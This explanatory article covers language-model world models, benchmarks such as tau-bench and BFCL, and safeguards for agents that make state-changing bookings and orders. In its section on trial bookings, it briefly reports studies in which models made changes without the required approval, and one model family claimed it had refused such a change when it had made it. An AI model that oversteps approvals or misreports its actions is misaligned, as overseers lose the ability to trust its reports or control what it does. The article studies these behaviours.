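# Language models as world models for planning bookings, orders and other tool calls that change state

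## How an agent can plan with predicted responses

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software. For example, an agent might call `book_flight` with a flight number and a passenger's name as arguments. The software executes the call and returns a response, usually a short block of text, which the model reads before choosing the next call. These agents browse websites, edit code and handle customers' requests.

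Many agents are reactive, meaning that they choose each action from what they have observed so far, without first predicting what it would do. In their June 2026 survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues argue that world models should fill this gap. A world model predicts the next state or response of an environment, given the history and an action. With one, an agent can try several calls on the world model and send only the most promising call to the real system. This is useful because calls to the real system can change its state. As Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025) point out in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, nobody can execute several payments and be content that one of them was right.

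### One seat, before noon, under $300

Suppose a traveller wants one seat on a morning flight for less than $300, and the agent has three tools. `search_flights` is a read-only call, which looks up flights and fares without changing the airline's records. `book_flight` and `cancel_booking` are state-changing calls, which alter those records, so later calls get different results. An environment in which earlier calls can affect later results in this way is stateful.

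Most of the vocabulary for such problems comes from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains it using the example of a robot lost in an office building, and the same terms fit a booking agent with little change.

- The **state**, *s*, is everything in the airline's system that bears on the task: the seats left on each flight, the current fares, the traveller's bookings and the charges to the card.
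- An **action**, *a*, is a tool call with its arguments.
- The **transition function**, *T(s, a, s′)*, gives the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into state *s′*. On a flight with room, `book_flight` removes a seat from the count, writes a booking and charges the card. On a full flight it changes nothing.
- An **observation**, *o*, is what the agent gets to see, here the tool's response. A second function, *O(s′, a, o)*, gives the probability of each response once the action has led to *s′*.
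- The **reward** is a number that marks success. The simplest version is 1 if the traveller ends up with exactly one morning seat under $300, and 0 otherwise.

The part of the agent that proposes actions is its policy.

The agent sees tool responses but not the database behind them. A search shows the seats that were free when it ran, and another customer may have bought one since. The agent therefore faces a partially observable decision process and needs a memory. If every response revealed the whole state, this would be an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the current state and the action are enough to predict what comes next.

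Suppose `book_flight` times out. The error message looks the same whether or not the airline recorded the booking, and an agent that reacted to the latest response alone would send the call again and perhaps buy two seats. The remedy in Kaelbling and colleagues' framework is a belief state: a probability for every state the world might be in. After each action and observation the agent computes a new belief *b′* from the old belief *b*:

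*b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)*

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor *O* then gives more weight to states in which the observed response was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the last search showed four seats, and the agent thinks there is a 0.5 probability that its booking for one seat went through. There is also a 0.1 probability that one other customer has bought a seat since that search, and a 0.9 probability that nobody has. A new search shows three seats. That result has a probability of 0.9 if the booking exists and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the agent's belief that the booking exists rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

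A language model agent keeps the transcript of earlier calls and responses in its prompt and draws any inferences about the hidden records from that transcript, seldom doing this arithmetic.

Kaelbling and colleagues do not formally distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does some of both. Booking tools do too, since an agent learns that a flight is full when `book_flight` refuses the request. In practice, `book_flight` differs from `search_flights` in how much harm a mistake can do.

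### Two uses for a learned model

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn a good policy from rewards. In model-free methods, the agent learns by trial and error in the environment itself: it acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. An agent that learned to book flights this way would have to make many bookings, including bad ones. Model-based methods add a model of how actions change the environment's state and use it to plan. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes the field as the integration of reinforcement learning with planning and divides it into two steps, learning the model and then fitting planning into the cycle of learning and acting. The second step includes deciding how to divide effort between planning and collecting real data.

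An agent can use a learned model to practice. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presents Dyna, a class of architectures in which a single process works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. In the simplest versions, each real step both improves the policy directly and corrects the model. Between real steps, the agent takes imagined steps in the model and learns from them as if they had happened. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (Sutton, 1991) allows for world models that are often wrong, and has the agent act on what it perceives without planning first. A booking agent built this way would practice overnight and respond to requests in the morning without stopping to plan. Developers now take a similar approach when they train language model agents on simulated tools.

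The other use is to look ahead at the moment of decision. The usual procedure is model predictive control, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, adopt for web agents and credit to work from 1989. At each step *t* the policy proposes a set of candidate actions *Aₜ*. A simulation function predicts what would follow each candidate, given the latest observation *oₜ*, and a scoring function rates each predicted outcome. The agent then executes

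*aₜ = the action a in Aₜ with the highest score(sim(oₜ, a))*

and observes the real response, and the whole procedure starts again. The number of steps that the simulation covers is the planning horizon, *H*. With *H* = 1 the agent predicts only the immediate response to each call. With *H* = 2 the policy has to propose a second action inside the prediction, and the world model has to predict from its own earlier output, so a mistake in the first step spoils the second.

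However many actions the agent simulates, it executes only the first, then starts the next simulation from the tool's real response. This limits the effect of prediction errors. Li and colleagues call the short-horizon version of this procedure propose–simulate–score.

### The loop with three candidate calls

In the traveller example, the agent has called `search_flights` once, and the response lists two morning flights. The 07:10 costs $270, with a note that this fare carries a $45 booking fee. The 09:25 costs $290 with all fees included. The policy proposes three calls, and the agent runs five simulations of each.

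| Candidate call | Predicted response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `book_flight`, 07:10 | Booking confirmed, $315 charged | 0 |
| `book_flight`, 09:25 | Booking confirmed, $290 charged (four simulations); flight full (one simulation) | 0.9 |
| `search_flights`, next page of results | More flights, no booking yet | 0.5 |

The scores use the scale of Gu and colleagues: 1 for a simulation that completes the task, 0.5 for one that is on track and 0 for one that is incorrect, averaged over the simulations. Four of the five simulations for the 09:25 complete the task. In the fifth, the flight is full, which counts as on track because the traveller is no worse off. The 09:25 therefore scores (4 × 1 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.9, and the agent sends that call.

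Suppose the airline replies that the fare has just gone up to $310 and that it has booked nothing. None of the simulations included this response. The agent has committed to only one call, not a longer plan, so it simulates again from the new response. Both flights now cost too much, so the agent chooses to search further.

If the world model had missed the $45 fee on the 07:10, it would have predicted a total of $270, the call would have scored 1, and the agent would have bought a seat over the traveller's limit. `cancel_booking` might reverse the purchase, or it might add its own charge. Planning therefore depends on fidelity, meaning how closely the predicted responses and state changes match those of the real environment. Some details matter far more than others, and a prediction can get the wording of the confirmation wrong without doing harm. Averaging can also hide risk. A call that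 completes the task in nine simulations and buys the wrong seat in the tenth also scores 0.9, so it still ranks above another search, which could do no damage.

### One language model in three roles

The loop needs a policy, a world model and a scoring function. One language model can serve as all three, because each job consists of writing text in response to a different prompt. As the policy, the model proposes the next call. As the world model, it predicts what the tool would return for a given call. As the scoring function, it evaluates whether a predicted response satisfies the traveller's request.

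In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) built a system on this idea called Reasoning via Planning, or RAP. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) credits them with introducing world models and agent models to reasoning problems that language models had previously tried to solve directly. Li and colleagues also point to LLM-MCTS, a system from the same year that used a language model in a similar way to plan household tasks.

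RAP's planning test was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver must restack up to five blocks into a given arrangement. The state is a text description of the blocks, and an action is picking up or stacking a block. After each proposed move, the language model predicts which facts about the blocks change, and the program updates the description. The move's score combines the probability that the language model assigns to it with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets. For logic problems, Hao and colleagues asked the language model a question about its own work, such as whether the reasoning step is correct, and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score.

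On top of this sits Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that grows a tree of possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. Each round goes down the existing tree from the starting state, and at every state *s* it picks the action with the largest value of

*Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) ÷ N(c))*

Here *Q* is the average reward expected from the action, *N(s)* counts earlier visits to the state, and *N(c)* counts visits to the state *c* that the action leads to. The second term is large for rarely tried branches, and the weight *w* sets how strongly the search favors them. At a leaf of the tree, the language model proposes several new actions and predicts their results. The search then follows one sequence of predicted actions to its end and uses the rewards along it to update the *Q* values on the path.

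The language model in the main experiment was LLaMA-33B, which is small by present standards. When it wrote out a plan step by step, it solved 17% of the puzzles that need two moves, 2% of those that need four and none of those that need six. More attempts barely helped, and the four-move figure reached only 7% even when one correct plan out of ten counted as success. With twenty rounds of search over its own predictions, the same model solved 100% of the two-move puzzles, 88% of the four-move puzzles and 42% of the six-move puzzles. Its overall average of 64% was a third higher, in relative terms, than the average for GPT-4, a much stronger model that wrote its plans without search. That lead came almost entirely from the shorter puzzles, because GPT-4 solved 40% of the six-move puzzles, nearly as many as LLaMA-33B with search. In a later run with the larger Llama-2 70B and no hint about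 the length of the solution, RAP solved 74% of six-move puzzles, 48% of eight-move puzzles and 9% of twelve-move puzzles.

Hao and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the predicted states, which let the search identify legal moves, and partly to backtracking. The search could backtrack without undoing any real moves because the language model simulated the entire sequence. This is possible in Blocksworld because it has few rules and the starting description contains every relevant fact. An airline's fares, however, can change while the agent is planning, so a booking agent has to stop simulating, execute a call and check the response.

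Li and colleagues sort later designs first by where the prediction happens. In many systems a language model writes the predicted state itself, either from a prompt alone or after further training on recorded transitions. In others it writes a program that produces the next state when run. Code suits environments with fixed rules, including some tool interfaces, and its results are reproducible, but developers must write it separately for each environment. World models may predict the full next state where responses are short, or only the change where the state is a web page thousands of words long. Predictions range from a single step to complete rollouts, which are whole sequences of actions and responses. Some agents use the world model only as a verifier that passes or rejects a call the policy has already chosen. One language model may fill every role, but some teams train a separate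 predictor, which can serve many different agents as long as each can work with its output format. The amount of training data needed also varies widely. Li and colleagues report that accuracy levels off after about 20,000 recorded trajectories for closed text games but was still rising at 160,000 in a tool-use environment.

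## An airline booking desk, where trial bookings cannot be taken back

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents in a simulated airline and a simulated online shop. The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations, and the agent can reach it only through tool calls. Six of the airline's thirteen tools change the records. They book or cancel a reservation, update its flights, passengers or baggage, and send a customer a certificate that works like a voucher. The other seven look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human. The shop has 50 products, 1,000 orders and seven state-changing tools, mostly for cancelling, modifying, returning and exchanging orders. All the tools are Python functions, and the same call on the same database always has the same result.

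Each business also has a written policy, which the agent receives in its prompt. The software enforces some of the rules, for example by returning an error when a payment method is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the others itself. The free baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. A call can therefore return a normal confirmation and still break the policy.

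A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that such a model is an imperfect stand-in for a person. In one retail task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts.

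When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single final state that the instructions and the policy allow. The agent passes this task if it has returned the bottle, changed nothing else and told Davis both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. It may look things up any number of times. The check is incomplete because an agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the policy and still pass.

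A trial action can spoil a task even when it costs nothing. The shop allows only one exchange per order. In another task, the customer wanted to exchange two items from one order, but GPT-4o exchanged one of them first and then could not exchange the other.

### Successors and scores in 2026

GPT-4o was the best model in the original tests, solving 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Current models do much better. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led the airline leaderboard with 80.0% on OpenRouter's page for *τ²-Bench*, the direct successor to τ-bench. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to the companies that host models, uses these tasks to compare the hosts, not to find the most capable model. τ²-Bench also adds a telecom help desk where both the customer and the agent can call tools, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains.

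Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) report in *A Matter of TASTE* that some models score close to the maximum on τ²-Bench. They generated harder tasks for the same three businesses, with vaguer customers and decoys such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the existing tasks, depending on the domain, and between 28% and 61% on the new ones.

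*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains, with tools that change from one version to the next. The best result was 42.3%, from GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software. The scoring is more lenient than τ-bench's in one respect, because an agent succeeds if its changes to the database include all the required ones. An agent that booked the right seat and then a second seat would still pass, whereas it would fail in τ-bench.

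### Why four attempts are worse than one

In mathematics, sampling many answers works well. A model can write a hundred attempts at a proof, a proof checker can test each one, and a single valid proof is enough. The 99 failures cost computing time and leave the theorem as it was. Programmers do the same with code and unit tests, and they measure the result with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For customer service, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent tries a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates are

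*pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)*

*pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. Researchers then average each estimate over the tasks.

If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* is *p*^*k*. For *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, and pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Pass@4 is the relevant measure for someone looking for a proof, who needs only one success, but an airline with four customers who make the same request cares about pass^4, the chance that all four get the right booking.

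If the agent executes all four calls for one customer and each call produces a booking, the customer ends up with an average of 3.2 correct bookings and 0.8 wrong ones. The customer wanted only one booking, but has four even in the 41% of cases where every call is correct.

These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. If an agent always succeeded on 80% of tasks and always failed on the rest, pass@4 and pass^4 would both be 80%. Measured results lie between these two extremes. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on flight, hotel, restaurant and similar requests in 25 domains. The best model, Gemma4-31B, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 61.3% of tasks and all three times on 41.1%.

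An agent could also execute one call at a time and stop at the first correct booking. With *p* = 0.8 and at most four calls, it would still make about 0.25 wrong bookings per customer, and it would have to recognize each mistake. Recognizing a mistake is hard because the agent believed the call was right when it chose it, and the airline confirms an unsuitable flight in the same words as a suitable one. The agent's own report may also be wrong. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) compared databases before and after 2,128 runs of nine models on business software. One model family made a change that required prior approval while stating that it had refused, so graders who read only the transcript would have scored those runs as safe.

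Sampling four booking calls as text does no harm if none are sent, but best-of-*k* also needs a check on each one. Unlike a proof, a booking call can't be checked from its text alone, because the text doesn't show whether the flight is full or what the final charge will be. Checking the call requires executing it.

### What a trial booking leaves behind

The most obvious problem with trial bookings is that they cost money. Suppose a seat costs $290 and the airline charges $50 for a cancellation. An agent that books four seats and cancels three puts $1,160 on the customer's card until the refunds arrive, and spends $150 on fees.

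Parallel attempts also interfere with each other. If four attempts try to book the last seat on a flight at the same moment, one succeeds and the other three fail because the flight is full, even if those three calls were well chosen. The formulas for pass@k assume independent attempts, and benchmark designers ensure this by starting each attempt from a fresh copy of the database, as Khurdi did for each run. A live desk has only one database, so a pass@k measured on fresh copies can overstate what repeated attempts would achieve there.

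Attempts made one after another don't collide, but fares and stock can change between them. If the second attempt costs more than the first, the agent can't tell whether it chose a worse call or just called later. τ-bench doesn't include this problem, because only the agent changes its database during a task.

Some effects cannot be reversed. Once the airline has emailed a confirmation, the customer may have read it and booked a hotel. Khurdi groups outgoing messages with deletions as effects that the available tools cannot undo, and separates both from changes made without a required approval. An administrator can restore the record after an unapproved change, but this doesn't supply the missing approval.

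Many services also limit how many calls a client can make per minute. Four attempts per customer use up that allowance four times as fast, and a run of bookings and cancellations on one card may look like fraud.

### Going back by resetting the site

Some agents do try actions for real and then go back. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built one for WebArena and VisualWebArena, two benchmarks made of working copies of popular kinds of website, including shops and forums. The program keeps a list of the pages it has reached and repeats these steps:

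1. It takes the most promising page from the list.
2. It has a language model score the page 20 times, on the same scale of 1, 0.5 and 0 as in the flight example, and averages the scores.
3. If the score passes a threshold, or the program has already examined 20 pages, it stops and returns to the best page so far.
4. Otherwise the agent proposes up to five actions. The program executes each of them on the site and adds the resulting pages to the list.

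All five actions have to start from the same page, so the program must keep returning to it. The browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position, so Koh and colleagues reset the whole site to its starting state and replay the actions that led to the page. If those actions included placing an order, the reset deletes the order and the replay places it again, so the site still holds only one order.

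The search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, but it made the agent much slower. On a sample of 200 tasks, tree search succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 24.5% for a single attempt. Best-of-*k*, in which the agent carries out several complete attempts and a language model picks one, levelled off at about 30%. Best-of-*k* is also riskier than tree search on a site with real orders, because the agent has to finish each attempt, including the purchase, before the language model can score it.

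Customers cannot reset a live airline site, so the first order stays in the database and the replay adds a second. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that an agent on a real site would have to avoid actions that are hard to undo. They suggest using a classifier to spot such actions, writing rules by hand for pages that should be off limits, or running the search in a world model instead.

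*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) makes tree search safer without a world model. It separates temporary state, such as open menus and half-filled forms, from persistent state, such as the site's database and the browser's cookies. To go back, the agent opens a second browser tab, jumps to the nearest saved web address and repeats only the small steps after it. Before each step, it compares the page with a stored snapshot and abandons the attempt if they differ.

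The agent also has to recognize which actions change persistent state. Before acting, it treats most buttons and the Enter key as risky, and links as safe. Afterwards it checks the browser's network traffic for POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests, which usually change something on the server, unlike GET requests, which normally just fetch data. When the agent detects a lasting change, it discards every earlier page and starts a new search tree from the current one.

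With GPT-4o, this agent completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks. It can explore a shop freely up to the payment button, which is much of the work in a typical purchase. But the network check detects a purchase only after it has happened, and the agent cannot try two purchases and keep the better one.

### How much errors at state-changing calls matter

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, tested whether mistakes at state-changing calls do more damage than other mistakes. For each τ-bench task they took a successful run as a reference. They then counted how many more or fewer state-changing calls each other run contained, and did the same for the remaining actions. A logistic regression, which estimates how each count affects the odds of success, gave the following reductions for each additional mismatch:

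| Model | Airline, state-changing | Airline, other | Retail, state-changing | Retail, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so an agent with an 80% chance of success has odds of 4 to 1. Reducing those odds by 96% leaves 0.16 to 1, or a chance of about 14%. Reducing them by 19% leaves a chance of about 76%. State-changing calls made up only 14–18% of all steps.

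The scoring rule partly explains this result. τ-bench compares final databases, so an extra search cannot directly cause a failure, while an extra booking nearly always does. The regression also includes only the number of calls, not their contents, so an agent that makes one booking, but for the wrong flight, shows no mismatch. The figures are therefore better evidence of where an agent should take care than of how often its bookings are wrong.

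Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard on this finding, also called SABER. Before a state-changing call, a second model restates the call in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. The agent also receives a short reminder of the relevant rules, and the program trims old parts of the conversation from the agent's prompt. Everything else proceeds without interruption, so the customer has to confirm something in roughly one turn out of six.

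Before measuring the effect, the team corrected the benchmark, because the customer's instructions in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks lacked necessary details, such as which of two credit cards to use. On the corrected airline tasks, the safeguard raised Qwen3-Thinking's score from 58.5% to 78.2%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.1% to 80.3% and GPT-5's from 78.9% to 82.0%. The retail results ranged from a gain of 10.8 percentage points for Qwen3-Thinking to a loss of 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

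In a separate test with Qwen3-Thinking on the airline tasks, the reminder and the confirmation each added about 10 points, and together they added about 20. On the retail tasks, using either one alone worked slightly better than using both. Confirmation catches a call that doesn't match what the customer wants, but not a fee or a full flight that neither the customer nor the agent knows about.

### Safer ways to try a booking

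The simplest precaution is to make read-only calls first. They use few resources, and the agent can look up many details it might otherwise guess, such as the baggage allowance or the fare rules. However, the seat may sell after the search, and the agent learns only when it books whether the bank accepts the card.

A price quote removes some of this uncertainty, because the seller promises a price for a stated period. A temporary hold also takes the seat off sale, usually without the full charge. An agent could hold seats on two flights, compare the complete terms, pay for one and release the other. This is close to ideal for choosing between two known flights, but the airline has to offer holds, and none of τ-bench's airline tools can place one. A hold also changes state, because it keeps the seat from other customers, and this gives airlines a reason to limit how many holds one client can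 place.

In a dry run, the server performs the checks for a real booking and reports what it would change, but saves nothing. An agent could send four different bookings as dry runs and compare the reports. Where dry runs are available, they are better than a learned world model because the airline's own software makes the prediction. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes a related design called a staged commit, in which the agent's changes wait until a person or an automated check approves them. Developers have to build these functions into each tool, though. A dry run also can't include decisions by other companies, such as the bank, and its report may be out of date by the time the agent books.

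A company that runs its own booking system can execute each candidate call on a separate copy of its database and compare the results. A traveller's agent can't do this because it has no access to the airline's database. Even the company's copies leave out much of what surrounds the database. A coding-agent benchmark also called *SABER* (2026) runs its tests in sandboxes, which are isolated environments. According to its paper, these do not fully reproduce production systems with several users' permissions and long-running services.

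Rehearsal on a copy also protects only the exact call the agent rehearsed. If the agent generates its action again on the live system, it may do something else. In Khurdi's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made an unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs of the same task, so a single rehearsal would have shown no unapproved change 84% of the time.

Idempotency keys let an agent safely retry a booking request that timed out. The agent attaches a unique identifier to the request, and the server stores it with the result. If the agent sends the request again with the same key, the server returns the stored result without booking or charging a second time. tianpan.co recommends deriving the key from the agent's run and the step number, so that a retry automatically carries the same key. The keys don't help the agent compare different bookings by trying them, because four bookings sent with four keys would all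 be real. A server that receives a different booking under an old key should reject it or return the old result.

The remaining option is to act and then repair the damage with a compensating action, such as a cancellation or a refund. The agent records each completed step and how to reverse it, and if the plan fails, it reverses the steps, starting with the most recent. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026) study travel-booking agents in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*. They separate errors that a retry fixes from bookings that go through but conflict with the rest of the trip. A monitor checks the plan after every booking and calls for a new plan when it finds a conflict. Because the booking has already been made by then, they also recommend plans that avoid dead ends.

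How well compensation works depends on the seller's terms. Under τ-bench's airline policy, a customer's right to cancel depends on conditions such as having booked within the last 24 hours or having bought insurance, so a mistaken booking that can be cancelled at first may not be cancellable later. Even if the customer cancels in time, the cheaper fare they gave up for the wrong flight may no longer be available.

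## DyMo: one model that writes the tool call and predicts its result

Holds, dry runs and staged commits all depend on the company that runs the booking system. Guo and colleagues propose dynamics modelling (DyMo), which needs nothing from that company when the agent chooses a call. They train one language model both to write a tool call and to predict what the tool will return.

To choose a call, the model runs the propose–simulate–score loop one step ahead, doing the proposing, simulating and scoring itself. Guo and colleagues call this self-verification sampling. Unlike RAP, which relied on prompts alone, DyMo trains the model on the results of real calls. They started with Cohere's Command R7B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, and tested on version 2 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL-V2).

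### The benchmark and its checker

In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) aim to measure whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments, across thousands of functions. Each BFCL-V2 task gives the model a user's request and a list of tool descriptions, and the model answers once. According to Salesforce, hobbyists and companies contributed many of the functions and requests in version 2, and version 3 was the first to include tasks with several turns.

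Guo and colleagues report three main categories of prompts. In the largest, with 2,501 prompts, the model has to write one or more calls that match a reference answer. In the "irrelevance" category, with 1,122 prompts, none of the tools fits the request, so the model should not call any. In the "relevance" category, with only 18 prompts, a tool does fit and the model should use it.

The checker grades a call without running the function. It parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured list of the function's name and its arguments, and compares names, types and values with the reference. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the request is for the humidity in Miami over the next seven days, and the reference lists "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL" as acceptable locations.

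The checker makes mistakes that can account for a difference of two or three points on BFCL. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) graded GPT-5.3-chat's answers to 2,351 single-turn BFCL tasks with the original checker and with their own, which tolerates harmless differences such as the order of items in a list. The original rejected 67 answers that the new one accepted and accepted 6 that the new one rejected, so the new checker raised the model's score from 84.13% to 86.73%. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) found a higher error rate in version 4 of BFCL. Experts disagreed with 20% of 200 verdicts, but the sample included multi-turn tasks, which are harder to grade.

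### Training on calls and on their results

The first stage of training is supervised, which means that the model learns to reproduce given answers. It uses two datasets. One pairs requests *x* with correct calls *y*. The other contains triplets: a request, a call that some model made, and the result *z* that came back, whether the call was right or wrong. For each dataset the loss is the usual one for language models, the negative log-probability of every token in the target:

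*L(calls) = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)*

*L(results) = −Σ log π(zₜ | x, y, z₁ … zₜ₋₁)*

Here π is the model, and the sums run over all tokens of all examples. The two losses differ only in the model's input and target output. For the second loss, if the input is the Miami request and a call with `days` set to 7, the target is a "pass" marker followed by a forecast. If `days` is −7, the target is an "error" marker followed by a message that the argument must be a positive integer.

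Companies that run tools already log this kind of data, and Guo and colleagues argue that developers have underused it. They took their own triplets from logs of earlier BFCL-V2 tests. The result data, unlike the call data, include material from the benchmark, so the model may have been trained on some test prompts, along with answers and verdicts.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each prompt the model writes two calls, *y₁* and *y₂*, the benchmark checks both, and each earns a reward of 1 or 0. The loss compares the two:

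*L(RL) = −Σ [(r₁ − r₂) log π(y₁ | x) + (r₂ − r₁) log π(y₂ | x)]*

Each *r* is the reward minus a penalty, (β/2) log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)), which discourages the model from moving far from π₀, the model at the start of this stage. If the first call passes and the second fails, *r₁ − r₂* is about 1, so training makes the first call more likely and the second less likely. If both pass or both fail, the rewards cancel and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. With an 80% success rate and independent calls, this would happen for 68% of prompts.

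The model can still learn from the prediction loss in those cases. DyMo adds this loss to the reinforcement learning stage, using the two calls the model has just written and the results they produced. The model therefore keeps learning what its own calls lead to, including the calls it typically gets wrong.

This stage needs an environment where the model can repeatedly try two calls for every prompt. DyMo therefore still requires trial and error, but it happens on a test server instead of a customer's booking, so a wrong call has no consequences.

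### Choosing among three candidate calls

When the trained model receives a request, self-verification sampling works as follows:

1. The model writes *c* candidate calls, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. For each candidate, it predicts the start of the result.
3. The program reads off the probability that the model assigns to the "pass" marker.
4. It outputs the candidate with the highest probability.

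Every result in the training data begins with one of the two markers, and the program needs only that marker to score a candidate. It can stop the prediction after the marker, so scoring takes little more compute than reading the candidate.

Guo and colleagues also let the model refuse. If the best candidate scores below their threshold of 0.92, the model sends nothing.

Suppose a traveller asks for one seat on the 09:25 flight on 14 May, and `book_flight` requires a flight, a date and a whole number of seats.

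| Candidate call | Likely start of the result | Probability of "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| 09:25, 14 May, `seats` = 1 | Pass | 0.95 |
| 09:25, 14 May, no value for `seats` | Error, missing argument | 0.30 |
| 09:25, 14 May, `seats` = "one" | Error, expected a whole number | 0.08 |

The program picks the first call and sends it, because 0.95 is above 0.92. If the traveller forgot to mention the date, each of the three candidates contains a guessed date, and the best scores 0.60. The program then refuses to send any of them, and the agent can ask for the date.

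If the 09:25 flight is full, the first call still scores 0.95. Neither the request nor the tool description includes the number of free seats, so the model has no basis for predicting that the airline will refuse the booking.

### What prediction training does for the calls

Learning to predict results might improve a model's calls even if it never uses the predictions. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained versions with and without the result data and the prediction loss. None of these versions chose among candidate calls. The figures are success rates in per cent, and the overall column weights each category by its number of prompts.

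| Training | Irrelevance | Calls matched to a reference | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, calls only | 58.05 | 70.26 | 66.50 |
| Supervised, calls and results | 76.32 | 72.88 | 73.89 |
| Then RL, no prediction in either stage | 89.81 | 76.13 | 80.22 |
| Then RL, prediction in the supervised stage only | 90.00 | 78.68 | 81.99 |
| Then RL, prediction in the RL stage only | 91.75 | 79.65 | 83.16 |
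| Then RL, prediction in both stages | 90.29 | 85.56 | 86.68 |

After supervised training, the largest gain is in irrelevance, where no available tool suits the request. A model that has seen many calls fail is less likely to call an unsuitable tool. It may also have become less likely to call any tool, since its score on the relevance prompts fell from 70.73% to 63.41%. But there are very few relevance prompts, and the score for ordinary calls rose slightly, which a general drop in tool calls wouldn't explain.

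Reinforcement learning made this gain redundant. It raised irrelevance detection to 89.81% without any prediction training, and to only 90.29% with prediction in both stages. After reinforcement learning, prediction training improved the calls instead, raising their score from 76.13% to 85.56% when both stages included it. The team measured these scores on the fifth of the prompts that it had kept out of reinforcement learning. There were 683 of these, 457 of them with reference calls. A score based on 457 prompts has a margin of error of three to four points, so the nine-point gain is solid, but the gains from including prediction in only one stage are less certain.

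Guo and colleagues note that their 8-billion-parameter model can match GPT-4o, which scored 82.14% overall. However, GPT-4o answered the whole benchmark and had not trained on it. A model that trains on four-fifths of the prompts can learn which of several reasonable ways of writing an argument the checker accepts. GPT-5.3-chat, a far more capable model, later scored only 84.13% on similar tasks, which suggests that this training matters a great deal.

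### What selection adds

The fully trained model succeeded on 84.26% of prompts overall with a single random candidate. Choosing between two candidates raised this to 86.71%, and the rate was 87.67% with four, 88.18% with eight and 88.43% with 64, so most of the gain came from the first few candidates.

A single random candidate is a weak baseline, however. The 86.68% in the table above comes from greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most likely next token, and this also needs only one call. Choosing between two random candidates only recovers the points lost to random sampling. Using 64 candidates scores 1.75 points higher than greedy decoding, which is less than the shift that a better checker produced for GPT-5.3-chat.

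Selection looks better on pass^k, the reliability measure from τ-bench. Guo and colleagues let the model choose among several candidates within each attempt.

| | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 87.68% | 89.02% |
| pass^32 | 67.11% | 78.05% |

Selection helped most at *k* = 32, even though the number of candidates per attempt shrank as *k* grew and was lowest there. Small improvements to single attempts add up when all 32 have to succeed.

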